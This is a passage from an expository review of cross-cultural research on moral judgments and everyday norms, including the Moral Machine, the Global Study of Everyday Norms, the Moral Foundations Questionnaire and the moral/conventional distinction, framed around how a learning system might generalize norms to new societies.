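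The researchers grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker than average in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had a comparatively weak preference for people over pets.

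Only two preferences were about equally strong in all three clusters: a weak one for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for people crossing legally over jaywalkers. The strongest preferences in a system's data therefore aren't necessarily the ones that vary least. Even views of jaywalkers varied between countries, since respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient.

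Before comparing countries, the researchers rescaled all nine preferences to have the same spread, so a small difference on a preference that countries nearly share could affect the clusters as much as a large difference on another. The clusters show how countries compare with each other, so a weaker preference for the young in the Eastern cluster does not mean that people there prefer the old.

One fair criticism is that the respondents were self-selected. Among the roughly 20,000 people who answered a survey on the same site after the trolley problems, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Awad and colleagues concede that their main sample may not match national populations either, but they point out that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more similar to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence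 that the answers reflect real differences between countries, though the estimates may still be wrong for people who never visit such a site.

"The Moral Machine experiment" also surveyed 492,921 users and found that no preference reversed when they were split by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion. This is only partly reassuring, because elderly or devout people who play an online game about self-driving cars may differ from those who don't. If young, educated internet users in different countries are more alike than their compatriots are, the study may also understate the differences between countries.

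The two-option format causes a different problem, because visitors had no way to say that the car should ignore age. Suppose half of them always save the young, while the other half ignore age and so save the young 50 per cent of the time. The young would then survive in 75 per cent of cases, which matches the real figure, but the same figure would appear if everybody leaned moderately towards the young. Half the people in the first population might be appalled by a car that sorted victims by age, and the average would not show it. An official German commission on automated driving has proposed banning any such distinction. Whether majority support could justify one is a moral question that can't be settled with these data.

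The scenarios also told visitors exactly who everyone was and who would die. A real car has to work with probabilities, and far more often than choosing who dies, it has to divide small risks, such as when it leaves room for a cyclist while a lorry is coming the other way. The experiment roughly shows which features people in different countries consider relevant, but it doesn't measure how they would trade a slight risk to one person against a slight risk to another.

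### How much intentions matter

Psychologists have often assumed that people everywhere consider intentions when they judge a wrong. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

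Participants heard stories in which someone hit a person, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. Some versions described the act as deliberate or gave the perpetrator a motive. Others described it as an accident or gave the perpetrator a reason not to do it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the perpetrator's reputation.

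Overall, the odds of a judgement one step harsher were five times as high for a deliberate act as for an accident. If an accident had a 50 per cent chance of the harsher judgement, for example, a deliberate act would have an 83 per cent chance. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, but by only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo.

The effect of intent also depended on the society. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. The offences for which intent mattered most in the Western samples did not show the same effect everywhere. For theft and poisoning, intent made a large difference in Los Angeles and little or none among the Hadza, the Himba and the people of Yasawa. However, with about 32 participants per society, the comparison for each offence was between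 roughly 16 people who heard a high-intent version and 16 who heard a low-intent one, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

People in nearly every society, including on Yasawa, judged a blow far less harshly if it was in self-defence, or if the person had to strike someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes counted as strong excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. An attacker's sincere belief that the blow was right did not make judgments less harsh in any society.

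Barrett and colleagues conclude that people's reasons for acting play some part in moral judgment everywhere, but that the part varies. Their evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that some societies don't care about intentions. Yasawa is in a region where norms in some contexts discourage speculating about other people's motives. Any bystander can see an attack or a fire, but recognizing an accident often requires inferring what someone was thinking. The islanders' answers may therefore partly reflect a local rule about discussing other minds. Verdicts alone don't show whether people are following such a rule or give intent little weight, so a system that learned leniency towards accidents in Los Angeles would need to find out which was the case.

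## Surveys and ethnographic records of values and everyday norms

Decisions about ordinary conduct, such as whether to take a phone call on a bus, are far more common than dilemmas about runaway boxcars. To study such conduct across many societies, researchers use large questionnaires and anthropologists' written records. These sources cover more behaviours and more societies than experiments do, but they record what people say, or what a visitor wrote about them, rather than what people do when they have something to lose.

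### Fifteen behaviours in ten situations

The broadest evidence on everyday norms comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms. Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. They combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing, crying and eating, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The main results come from the 17,288 people in 71 societies who answered before a deadline set in advance.

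Societies ranked the combinations in a similar order, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that someone who moves abroad will usually find a behaviour about as acceptable there as at home.

They also asked some participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main problem with it. Participants could call the behaviour vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, choose "other", or say that nobody would disapprove. People generally agree that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper in a cinema makes no sense. Between the more and less individualistic halves of the societies, the answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense.

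However, this question was about an imaginary critic. A person can know why someone else would object to swearing and still not mind it themselves, so agreement about the reason doesn't show that people mind swearing equally.

Eriksson and colleagues measured each society's priorities with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies that put protecting individuals first were more permissive overall. Each extra point on this scale was associated with a 0.28-point higher appropriateness rating, so the model predicts that Swedes (at 1.3) will rate an average combination of behaviour and situation about 0.9 points higher than Ethiopians (at −1.9). More individualistic societies were also especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that was inconsiderate or made no sense in the situation. These effects were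 less than half as large as the overall shift.

In the scoring formula, the societies have roughly the same features $\phi_i$ but different weights $w_i$, and each has its own constant that raises or lowers all its ratings. A system that has learned the features in one society could keep them in another and re-estimate only the weights and the constant.

Researchers can estimate the weights by asking people how relevant each concern is to them. Across the 71 societies, these answers correlated with the weights implied by people's ratings at 0.84 for inconsiderateness, but only 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for lacking sense. Asking directly therefore works well only for inconsiderateness.

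### Concerns that depend on the situation

A learner also needs to know whether a concern belongs to the behaviour or to the place. Eriksson and colleagues call this situational dependence, and define it as the share of the variation in a concern that the behaviour alone does not explain:

$$D=1-\frac{SS_{\text{behaviour}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

$SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between each combination's figure and the overall average. $SS_{\text{behaviour}}$ is the same sum, but with each combination's figure replaced by the average for its behaviour.

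Suppose nobody calls singing inconsiderate at a party but 40 per cent of people do in a library, while for arguing the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. Singing averages 20 per cent and arguing 60, each 20 points from the overall average of 40, so $SS_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 4 × 20², or 1,600. The four individual figures are 40, 0, 0 and 40 points from the overall average, so $SS_{\text{total}}$ is 3,200. Situational dependence is therefore 50 per cent.

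In the real data, the figure was 9 per cent for vulgarity, 60 per cent for inconsiderateness and 79 per cent for lacking sense. If people on a bus find a behaviour vulgar, people in a restaurant probably will too. A system that has learned that a behaviour is inconsiderate on a bus can infer much less about whether it is inconsiderate in a restaurant, because it also needs to know who is nearby and what they are trying to do.

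Judgments of what makes sense seem to depend partly on what is usual. People tended to rate combinations as more appropriate when they thought them more common, with a correlation of 0.84, and uncommon behaviour got lower ratings in more individualistic societies. Once Eriksson and colleagues allowed for this, those societies were almost no stricter than others about senseless behaviour. A local observer could therefore learn some of these norms by counting how often people do things. But the correlation doesn't show whether people approve of behaviour because it is common or do it because others approve.

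### Twenty years later

Everyday norms also vary over time. Gelfand and colleagues had collected ratings of 120 of the combinations between 2000 and 2003, and Eriksson and colleagues compared them with the new ratings in 22 societies. However, the order of the ratings had changed little, and people mostly still found the same things inappropriate.

The changes that did occur were small but went the same way in most places. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by 0.56 points on average. Ratings also rose for listening to music on headphones (by 0.48 points), eating (0.28) and reading a newspaper (0.20), each in at least 86 per cent of the societies. Ratings fell for flirting (by 0.34 points) and arguing (0.31), and each became more acceptable in fewer than one society in five. Familiarity might explain the change for headphones, but probably not for newspapers, which people presumably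 see less often now.

Eriksson and colleagues predicted that norms would change over time in the same way they differ between societies, as if every country were becoming more individualistic. As predicted, ratings rose overall, though by a negligible 0.03 points, and people became stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. But they also became stricter about vulgar behaviour, which they had been expected to tolerate more. A system that updated its old data by moving every society a little towards Sweden would have wrongly predicted more tolerance of vulgar behaviour.

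The researchers suggest that people now see vulgarity as a way of offending others and so object to it for the same reason they object to other inconsiderate acts. This is plausible, but they proposed it only after seeing the result. They also give flirting and cursing as examples of the stricter norms, but only flirting fits, because the average rating for cursing rose slightly, by 0.09 points. With only two surveys, nobody can tell whether any of these changes were gradual or happened in the last few years.

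### Who took part and what the survey left out

At least 55 per cent of the participants were students, and the average age was 27. Eriksson and colleagues found almost no difference between students and others in individualistic morality, and the samples' national scores on related values correlated at 0.72 and 0.81 with those from representative samples. This is good evidence that the samples reflect national values, but weaker evidence about the norms, since a student and a seventy-year-old could agree on the dilemmas and still disagree about using phones at a funeral. The scale of priorities also lacks full measurement invariance, so the predicted gap between Sweden and Ethiopia is only a rough estimate.

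The choice of behaviours probably makes societies look more alike than they are. The list includes things people do everywhere, such as eating, arguing and crying, but nothing like wearing shoes indoors or eating with a particular hand. The situations also don't include an ordinary evening at home. Some answers are missing from places where norms are likely to be unusual, because local requirements kept questions about kissing out of the survey in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and questions about flirting out of it in Kuwait.

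### Seven kinds of cooperation in the anthropological record

Ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of societies, include many people whom an online survey would never reach. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used them to test morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of living together. The theory predicts that people in every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property.

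The researchers took 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in 60 societies from a large archive, the Human Relations Area Files. They read each paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of 962 such judgments, 961 were positive. The exception was a passage about the Chuuk of Micronesia, which said stealing openly was admirable because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other passages described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

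*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words instead of having people read the text. Its dictionary includes "clan" for family, "gallant" for heroism and "ownership" for property. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | 60 societies, read by people | Same 60, word count | All 256, word count |
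|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (word count adds generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

A low figure can reflect missing records rather than a missing value. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more text in the archive, so many of the gaps are probably values that nobody wrote down. The 15 per cent for fairness is low partly because the definition was strict and excluded ordinary sharing.

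Because coders were instructed to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, the near-unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it seems. But they also looked for disapproval and found almost none, so the study is good evidence that societies that condemn these behaviours outright are rare.

The larger study adds less evidence than its 256 societies suggest, because it relies on a word count that cannot distinguish praise from condemnation and is often wrong about the topic. Alfano and colleagues checked the word count against the paragraphs that people had read, and found that 469 of the 579 paragraphs it flagged as being about family values were errors. They argue that it probably overestimates by about the same amount in the 196 new societies, which would make the true figures similar to those for the original 60. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody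 has checked the new societies by hand.

They also found only small differences between world regions. For each value, region explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in how often its words appeared. However, the typical paragraph had no words from a given value's list, and with data this sparse even a large regional difference could look small.

Spot checks found some real exceptions. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead of warriors. The record can also depend on who wrote it. One account says the Navajo insist on repaying every debt, while another says they see no moral obligation to return help.

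### Finding a value is different from ranking it

Both studies looked for the presence of a value, so they provide little evidence of what people do when two values conflict. A learner in a new society will often face such conflicts. If a shopkeeper's cousin and a better-qualified neighbour want the same job, knowing that people there value both family and community isn't enough to predict whom the shopkeeper will hire.

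Curry and colleagues had the impression that priorities among values vary between societies, though they did not measure this. Some societies seemed to put family before the group, while others put the group first. In some, people had an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while in others the wish to keep the group united outweighed that duty. They came across 18 open conflicts between values, half of them between helping family and helping the group.

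Priorities can also differ within one tradition. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius told a son not to report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow righteousness over his father. Wong doubts that every such conflict has a single correct answer.

The list of seven may also leave out much of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom points out in another comment that people everywhere care about sexual conduct and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious link to cooperation. Curry and colleagues reply that some of these rules may serve cooperation, for example by protecting public health, but they accept that the theory may not explain everything. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions more broadly whether lists that start from a theory cover the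 full range of concerns in non-Western societies, and tries to derive categories from those societies' texts instead.

Priorities may depend partly on how people make a living. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Trust, helpful behaviour and moral rules that apply to everyone were more prominent in the stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities. This fits the results of ultimatum game experiments, in which people in more market-integrated societies made higher offers. Enke offers tentative evidence that part of the link is causal, which those experiments could not show.

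### How much of the variation lies between countries

Questionnaires that score each person on several concerns can show priorities directly. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) revised the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the standard survey for a theory that traces morality to a handful of basic concerns. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most people in psychology studies.) The new version scores six concerns from 1 to 5 and splits fairness into equality (everyone should get the same) and proportionality (people who contribute more should get more).

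The researchers gave it to 3,902 people in 19 countries, in samples balanced by age, sex and politics. They report each country's average and spread, so we can work out what share of the variation is between countries, using the same method as for the two towns earlier.

| Concern | Lowest average | Highest average | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 | 10% |
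| Care | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 | 14% |
| Proportionality | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 | 14% |
| Authority | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 | 17% |
| Loyalty | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 | 18% |
| Purity | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 | 30% |

For every concern, most of the variation is between people in the same country. Nationality explains a larger share of the variation in purity, which covers things like chastity and foul language, than in any other concern, and it explains very little of the variation in equality. But the questionnaire's purity scores are also the least comparable across countries. By the usual rule of thumb, no more than 25 per cent of a scale's parameters should differ between countries, and for purity nearly 40 per cent of one kind of parameter did. The other five concerns met the standard.

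Japan comes last on five concerns and Egypt first on five, which is suspicious. Japanese respondents may care less about nearly everything, or they may avoid strong answers. Tests of measurement invariance wouldn't detect such a habit if it affected all the questions equally, because they are designed to find particular questions that people in one country answer unusually.

Ranking the concerns within each country avoids this problem. Either equality or purity had the lowest average in all 19 countries, though this may depend on how the questions are worded. The highest-scoring concern varied more. Care came first in nine countries and tied with proportionality in Belgium. Proportionality came first in four countries, including Russia and France, authority in Mexico, Peru and Colombia, and loyalty in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Several of these leads are tiny, but proportionality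 scored 0.31 points above care in Russia, and authority scored 0.17 points above care in Mexico.

Religion may be a better way to group people than country. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45, and these three groups explained 46 per cent of the variation, more than country did. Religion and country overlap heavily in these data, since most of the Muslims lived in four Arab countries. Even so, a system could probably predict someone's views on chastity better from their religion than from their nationality.

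Atari and colleagues also tested whether the concerns divide into those that protect individuals and those that hold groups together, the distinction behind Eriksson and colleagues' scale. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed a separate cluster, but in most of the countries all six concerns formed a single cluster, meaning that people who scored high on one concern tended to score high on the rest. This result is compatible with the scale, because its dilemmas make people choose between concerns, even if they would agree with every statement in a questionnaire. But it suggests that a system shouldn't assume that a person who cares a lot about loyalty cares less about suffering.

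The largest survey of economic preferences shows a similar pattern. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, and the tendency to return favours and to punish unfairness. Their Global Preference Survey reached 80,000 people in 76 countries, which by their figures hold 90 per cent of the world's population. The samples were representative, so the criticism about students doesn't apply here. The researchers used experiments to choose the questions and adjusted the sums of money in them for each country, as they explain in an appendix.

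Countries differed substantially on all this, but people within countries differed even more. *Moral Universalism*, a survey of 64,000 people in 60 countries, also found large variation within and between countries in how people think one should treat those in different relationships to them, such as friends and strangers.

Within countries, the preferences measured in the Global Preference Survey correlated with real decisions about saving, work and helping others. Falk and colleagues found that these preferences also varied with age, sex and cognitive ability, in ways that were partly specific to each country. If a system learns how patience changes with age in one country, that pattern may not hold in another.

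Explanations of national differences need similar care. *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026) compared people in 67 countries. By two measures of how strict a country's norms are, people in stricter countries cared more about being moral, but by a third they cared less.

### Broad values and particular rules

Whether a preference looks universal depends on how broadly one describes it. Curry and colleagues summarise earlier research on values in 20 countries, which found conformity, tradition, benevolence and concern for all people to be "close to universals". It also found that societies built around community gave more importance to tradition, conformity and benevolence, while societies built around contracts gave more to independence, stimulation and concern for all people. These findings are compatible because societies can share values but give them different importance.

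People approved of respecting property in 90 per cent of the 60 societies, more than for any other value. But Curry and colleagues noticed that here too the specific rules varied considerably. Societies differed in who could own things, whether men, women, children or chiefs, and in what they could own, which in some places included other people. Each of these narrower rules would have appeared in fewer societies if they had been counted separately.

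The rule against theft also depends on whose property it is. The coders' instructions describe it as not stealing "from your group at least". One ethnographer wrote that taking an enemy's cattle was a source of pride among the Bedouin. Sarakatsani shepherds in Greece admired a livestock thief who got away with it, and so did his victims, although they knew he had broken the law. A robot that learned "don't take other people's things" in one village would be right almost anywhere about a neighbour's tools, but it could badly misjudge how people felt about a raid on a rival village.

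A broad description of a value therefore applies across contexts more easily but settles fewer decisions. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* names this problem in its title. Fairness is probably the clearest example, because even people in the same room can agree that a division should be fair but disagree about which division is fair. In their comment on Curry and colleagues' study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which two people earned money together and one did three times as much work as the other. The one who worked more thought dividing the money by effort was fairer, while the other thought an equal split was.

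## Whether people themselves think a rule holds elsewhere

A system in a new place will rarely have a survey of the rule it needs to know about, but it can ask someone who follows the rule where they think it applies. For example, a pupil who thinks it is wrong to wear pyjamas to school can say whether it would still be wrong at a school that allowed it. Psychologists have asked such questions since the 1970s to separate moral rules, which people think hold whatever anyone decides, from conventional rules, which people think hold only where a group has adopted them. They call this the moral/conventional distinction.

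### Turiel's task

The psychologist Elliot Turiel designed the test to find out whether young children treat all rules alike. They should if, as his teacher Lawrence Kohlberg believed, they think an act is wrong simply because adults punish it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, an interviewer tells the child a short story in which someone breaks a rule, then asks a series of questions. The table shows the typical answers for a child who pushes another off a swing and a child who comes to school in pyjamas.

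| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts someone | It breaks a rule or custom, or leads to punishment |

Turiel and his followers, known as social domain theorists, call a judgment moral if the person thinks the act is wrong whatever the authority says and wherever it happens, and conventional if the person thinks its wrongness depends on both. Most children answer differently about the two kinds of act by their fourth birthday, so Kohlberg was wrong on this point. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, retells Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy who thought a school could let children go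 naked on hot days, but that hitting would be wrong even if the school allowed it, because it hurts people.

Researchers have found the same pattern in many countries and religions. Turiel also claimed that acts involving harm, injustice or a violation of rights produce the moral pattern, and that other breaches produce the conventional one. If he is right, a system could often predict how far people think a rule extends by working out whether breaking it hurts anyone. Critics have looked for exceptions, both harmless acts that people condemn everywhere and harmful acts that they excuse.

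### Offensive acts that harm nobody

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. Half were adults and half children aged 10 to 12. In each city, the better-off adults were university students, and the poorer adults included manual workers, night-school students and passers-by outside a McDonald's.

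The adults heard five stories that were meant to be offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave. A family eats its dog after a car kills it, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Interviewers tested whether people thought the rule held elsewhere by describing one foreign country where people often do what happens in the story and another where they never do, then asking whether both customs were fine or one was wrong. The table shows the percentage of adults who said one was wrong.

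| Group (30 adults each) | Pushing a child off a swing | Not wearing school uniform | Five offensive acts | Offensive acts the person called harmless but upsetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 83% | 40% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, students | 50% | 14% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 87% | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 60% | 13% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 87% | 10% | 63% | 60% |
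| Philadelphia, students | 67% | 7% | 14% | 10% |

Students mostly treated the offensive acts as matters of local custom, while poorer adults mostly thought them wrong everywhere. The gap between the classes was 43 points when averaged over the cities, while the largest gap between cities was less than 10 when averaged over the classes. Class would therefore have been more useful than country to a system predicting whether someone would condemn a foreign custom.

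The groups were small, and class was confounded with race in Philadelphia, because all the students were white and all the poorer adults were Black. But everyone interviewed in Porto Alegre was white, and the gap there was 35 points, so race is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Social domain theorists had already answered a similar challenge. In an earlier study, Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, judged it seriously wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, or for a widow to eat fish regularly, while Americans saw nothing wrong with either. Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Indians believed these acts did harm, because the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation and the fish would arouse the widow and lead her to offend her husband's spirit. On this account, the two groups differ in their beliefs about what causes harm ($\phi_i$ in the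 scoring formula), not in how much they care about harm ($w_i$).

That is why Haidt and colleagues asked whether anyone was hurt. Adults named a victim other than the person acting in only 13 per cent of cases, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm of any kind. The gap between the classes also remained for acts that people had said were harmless (last column of the table).

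In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) still deny that people intuitively see any wrongs as harmless, and emphasise how flexible perceptions of harm are. An experiment on table manners supports them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols had found that Americans thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the host allowed it. He took this as evidence that disgust can make a rule seem independent of authority. When the psychologist Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71 per cent of participants said the spitting affected the other guests negatively, and these participants were more likely than the others to object even when the host allowed it.

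Perceived harm convincingly explains the spitting case, where other people have to watch. It is less convincing for a flag cut up in private, when the person objecting has just said that nobody was hurt. People may sense a harm they don't report, but a theory that relies on this is very hard to test.

Another criticism is that Haidt and colleagues asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, but not whether an authority could permit the act. People also punish breaches of convention, so the punishment question is a poor way to tell moral rules from conventional ones. This doesn't affect the table, which uses only the question about other countries. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues later used questions much closer to Turiel's, in one study in Mongolia and another with Chinese participants, and also asked about harm. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts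 they called harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cross-cultural question remains unsettled, mainly because few studies have avoided the earlier problems of method.

### Harms that people excuse

Nearly all the harmful acts that researchers in Turiel's tradition asked about were things that happen in a playground, even when they tested psychopathic murderers. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, used harms more typical of adult life in an online survey of 1,635 people. Each person read two versions of one story and said after each whether the act was OK. In six of the nine stories, the versions differed in whether an authority had allowed or prohibited the act.

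| Act | OK if allowed | OK if prohibited | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% | 49 |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% | 39 |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% | 38 |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% | 16 |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% | 14 |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% | 10 |

Everyone saw both versions, so at least 49 per cent of those who read about the commandos changed their answer. Answers changed least for hair-pulling, a typical playground harm, which 86 per cent thought wrong even when it was allowed. How much authority affects people's judgments therefore varies widely from one harm to another, and a system given only the fact that an act was painful could not have predicted this variation.

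It is less clear that people were excusing something they considered a moral wrong. A sergeant who roughs up trainees against orders is also disobeying his superiors, so someone who sees nothing wrong with harsh training could object only to the disobedience and give the same answers as these participants.

Defenders of the distinction make a related point about justification. In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, people were much more likely to treat a harmful act as objectively wrong, including across cultures, when they saw it as unjust. Permission from the Pentagon may make the abuse look like a legitimate part of training that the commandos signed up for. People would then accept the abuse because they see no injustice in it, not because they tolerate injustice. If that is right, a system should check whether people think an act is unjust as well as whether it hurts.

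Two other stories varied when or where the act took place. Many more people accepted an officer's whipping of a drunken sailor when it happened 300 years ago than when it happened in 2004. But in the older version, there was also no law against whipping and almost everyone approved of it, so the effect may not be due to time alone. In the other story, 11 per cent accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 per cent accepted it in the American South. Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic, which is hard to accept because about nine in ten people rejected slavery in both places.

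The remaining story, about funerals where mourners eat part of a dead relative, counts against the view that disgust makes people extend a rule everywhere. In a foreign culture, 74 per cent of participants found the custom acceptable, but only 56 per cent did when the mourners were Californians.

### The same crime, long ago or far away

Yes-or-no answers can't show whether people consider a distant wrong less serious. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) had 237 adults judge the wrongs described in seven stories on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". The wrongs were serious ones such as theft, rape, wife-beating and bribing a witness. Five of the societies were small-scale, including the Tsimane of Bolivia and the people of Yasawa. The other two groups came from California and the Ukrainian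 village of Storozhnitsa.

Participants first rated each act as if it had happened recently and nearby. They then rated it three more times, supposing first that a local authority had called it "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and finally that it had happened in a distant society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly when they were remote in time or place. An authority's approval had a clear effect in four societies and a weaker, non-significant effect in the same direction in the other three. Ratings changed most in Storozhnitsa and least on Yasawa, with California in between.

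Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, objected that only a minority of participants had softened their judgment, and that even fewer had stopped calling the act wrong. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied, in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, that they had predicted weaker condemnation, not approval. Among people who changed their rating, those who became more lenient outnumbered those who became harsher by more than four to one for authority, nine to one for time and eleven to one for distance.

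These ratios probably overstate the effect. Anyone who began at "extremely bad" could only move towards leniency, so even careless answers would tend to go that way. The three questions also came in the same order every time, and the ratio rose with each one.

A later study reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) varied the order of the questions and used a nine-point scale, on which 1 is extremely bad and 5 is neutral, with 69 people in Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul. Average ratings started at about 2.0 in both cities. They rose most in Los Angeles when an authority approved of the act, to 2.43, and in Seoul when the act took place long ago, to 2.64. All the changes were statistically significant, but even the largest covered only about a fifth of the distance to neutral.

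Piazza and Sousa are right that most people still judge an act wrong when it happens in another time or place, and Fessler and colleagues are right that people tend to condemn it less severely then. As with the trolley problems, the direction of the preference carries over more reliably than its strength. But the evidence comes from very serious wrongs, and the spanking results suggest that people may reverse their judgments of milder ones more readily.

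### Do the answers go together?

A learner could ask fewer questions if one answer reliably predicted the others. For example, if someone said an act would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, the learner could assume that person would also object to the act in another country.

Some philosophers defend the distinction by comparing "moral judgment" to "water", a term for something whose essential properties scientists discover by studying clear examples. They argue roughly that if most clear cases of moral judgment share a cluster of features, that cluster shows what moral judgment is. The philosopher Victor Kumar adds that the cluster can have exceptions, so a few odd results don't refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the success of this defence "very much an open question". The playground evidence supports this defence, but the studies of adult harms count against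 it, though researchers still disagree about those studies' methods.

The known exceptions matter in practice. In one American study, Orthodox Jewish children thought that no authority could lift certain religious rules, but they didn't think the rules applied to everyone. A household robot in a kosher kitchen would need to learn that a guest can't give it permission to mix meat and milk, but that it can still make a cheeseburger for a neighbour who doesn't keep kosher. If it asked only about authority and assumed that a rule no one can lift applies to everyone, it would wrongly refuse the neighbour.

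Reichlin (2024), in *The Domain of Morality*, offers a different defence by proposing how we should define morality, so he can accept that people sometimes use the word in other ways. He argues that we would still expect everyone to accept a short list of basic prohibitions, such as the one against killing, even if some community rejected one of them. We expect nothing similar of table manners, though he concedes that some conventions are also important and hard to change. Sackris draws the opposite conclusion from the research, arguing that people treat some norms as more important than others but that there is no distinct kind of moral judgment. On this view, how someone regards a norm probably depends more on the context in which they consider it than on its content.

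*The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) recounts how philosophers worked for decades on a definition of morality without agreeing. A learning system doesn't need that definition to find out whether a person would still object after a particular change, because it can ask about the change without deciding whether the objection is moral.

### What a learning system gains by asking

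Asking could help the robot that couldn't tell whether its owner wanted shoes out of the hallway for safety or because of a house rule. The robot could have the owner imagine a home without the rule by asking, "Would it be wrong to leave shoes in the hallway of a family that doesn't mind?" If the owner says no, the robot has good reason to leave the next family's shoes alone until it learns more.

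How much an answer reveals depends on who gives it. Suppose a system is equally unsure whether a rule resembles the one against pushing children off swings or the one about school uniforms, and a person says that breaking it would be wrong in other countries too. Let $m$ be the share of that person's group who say this about pushing, and $k$ the share who say it about uniforms. The probability that the rule is of the first kind is then:

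$$P=\frac{m}{m+k}$$

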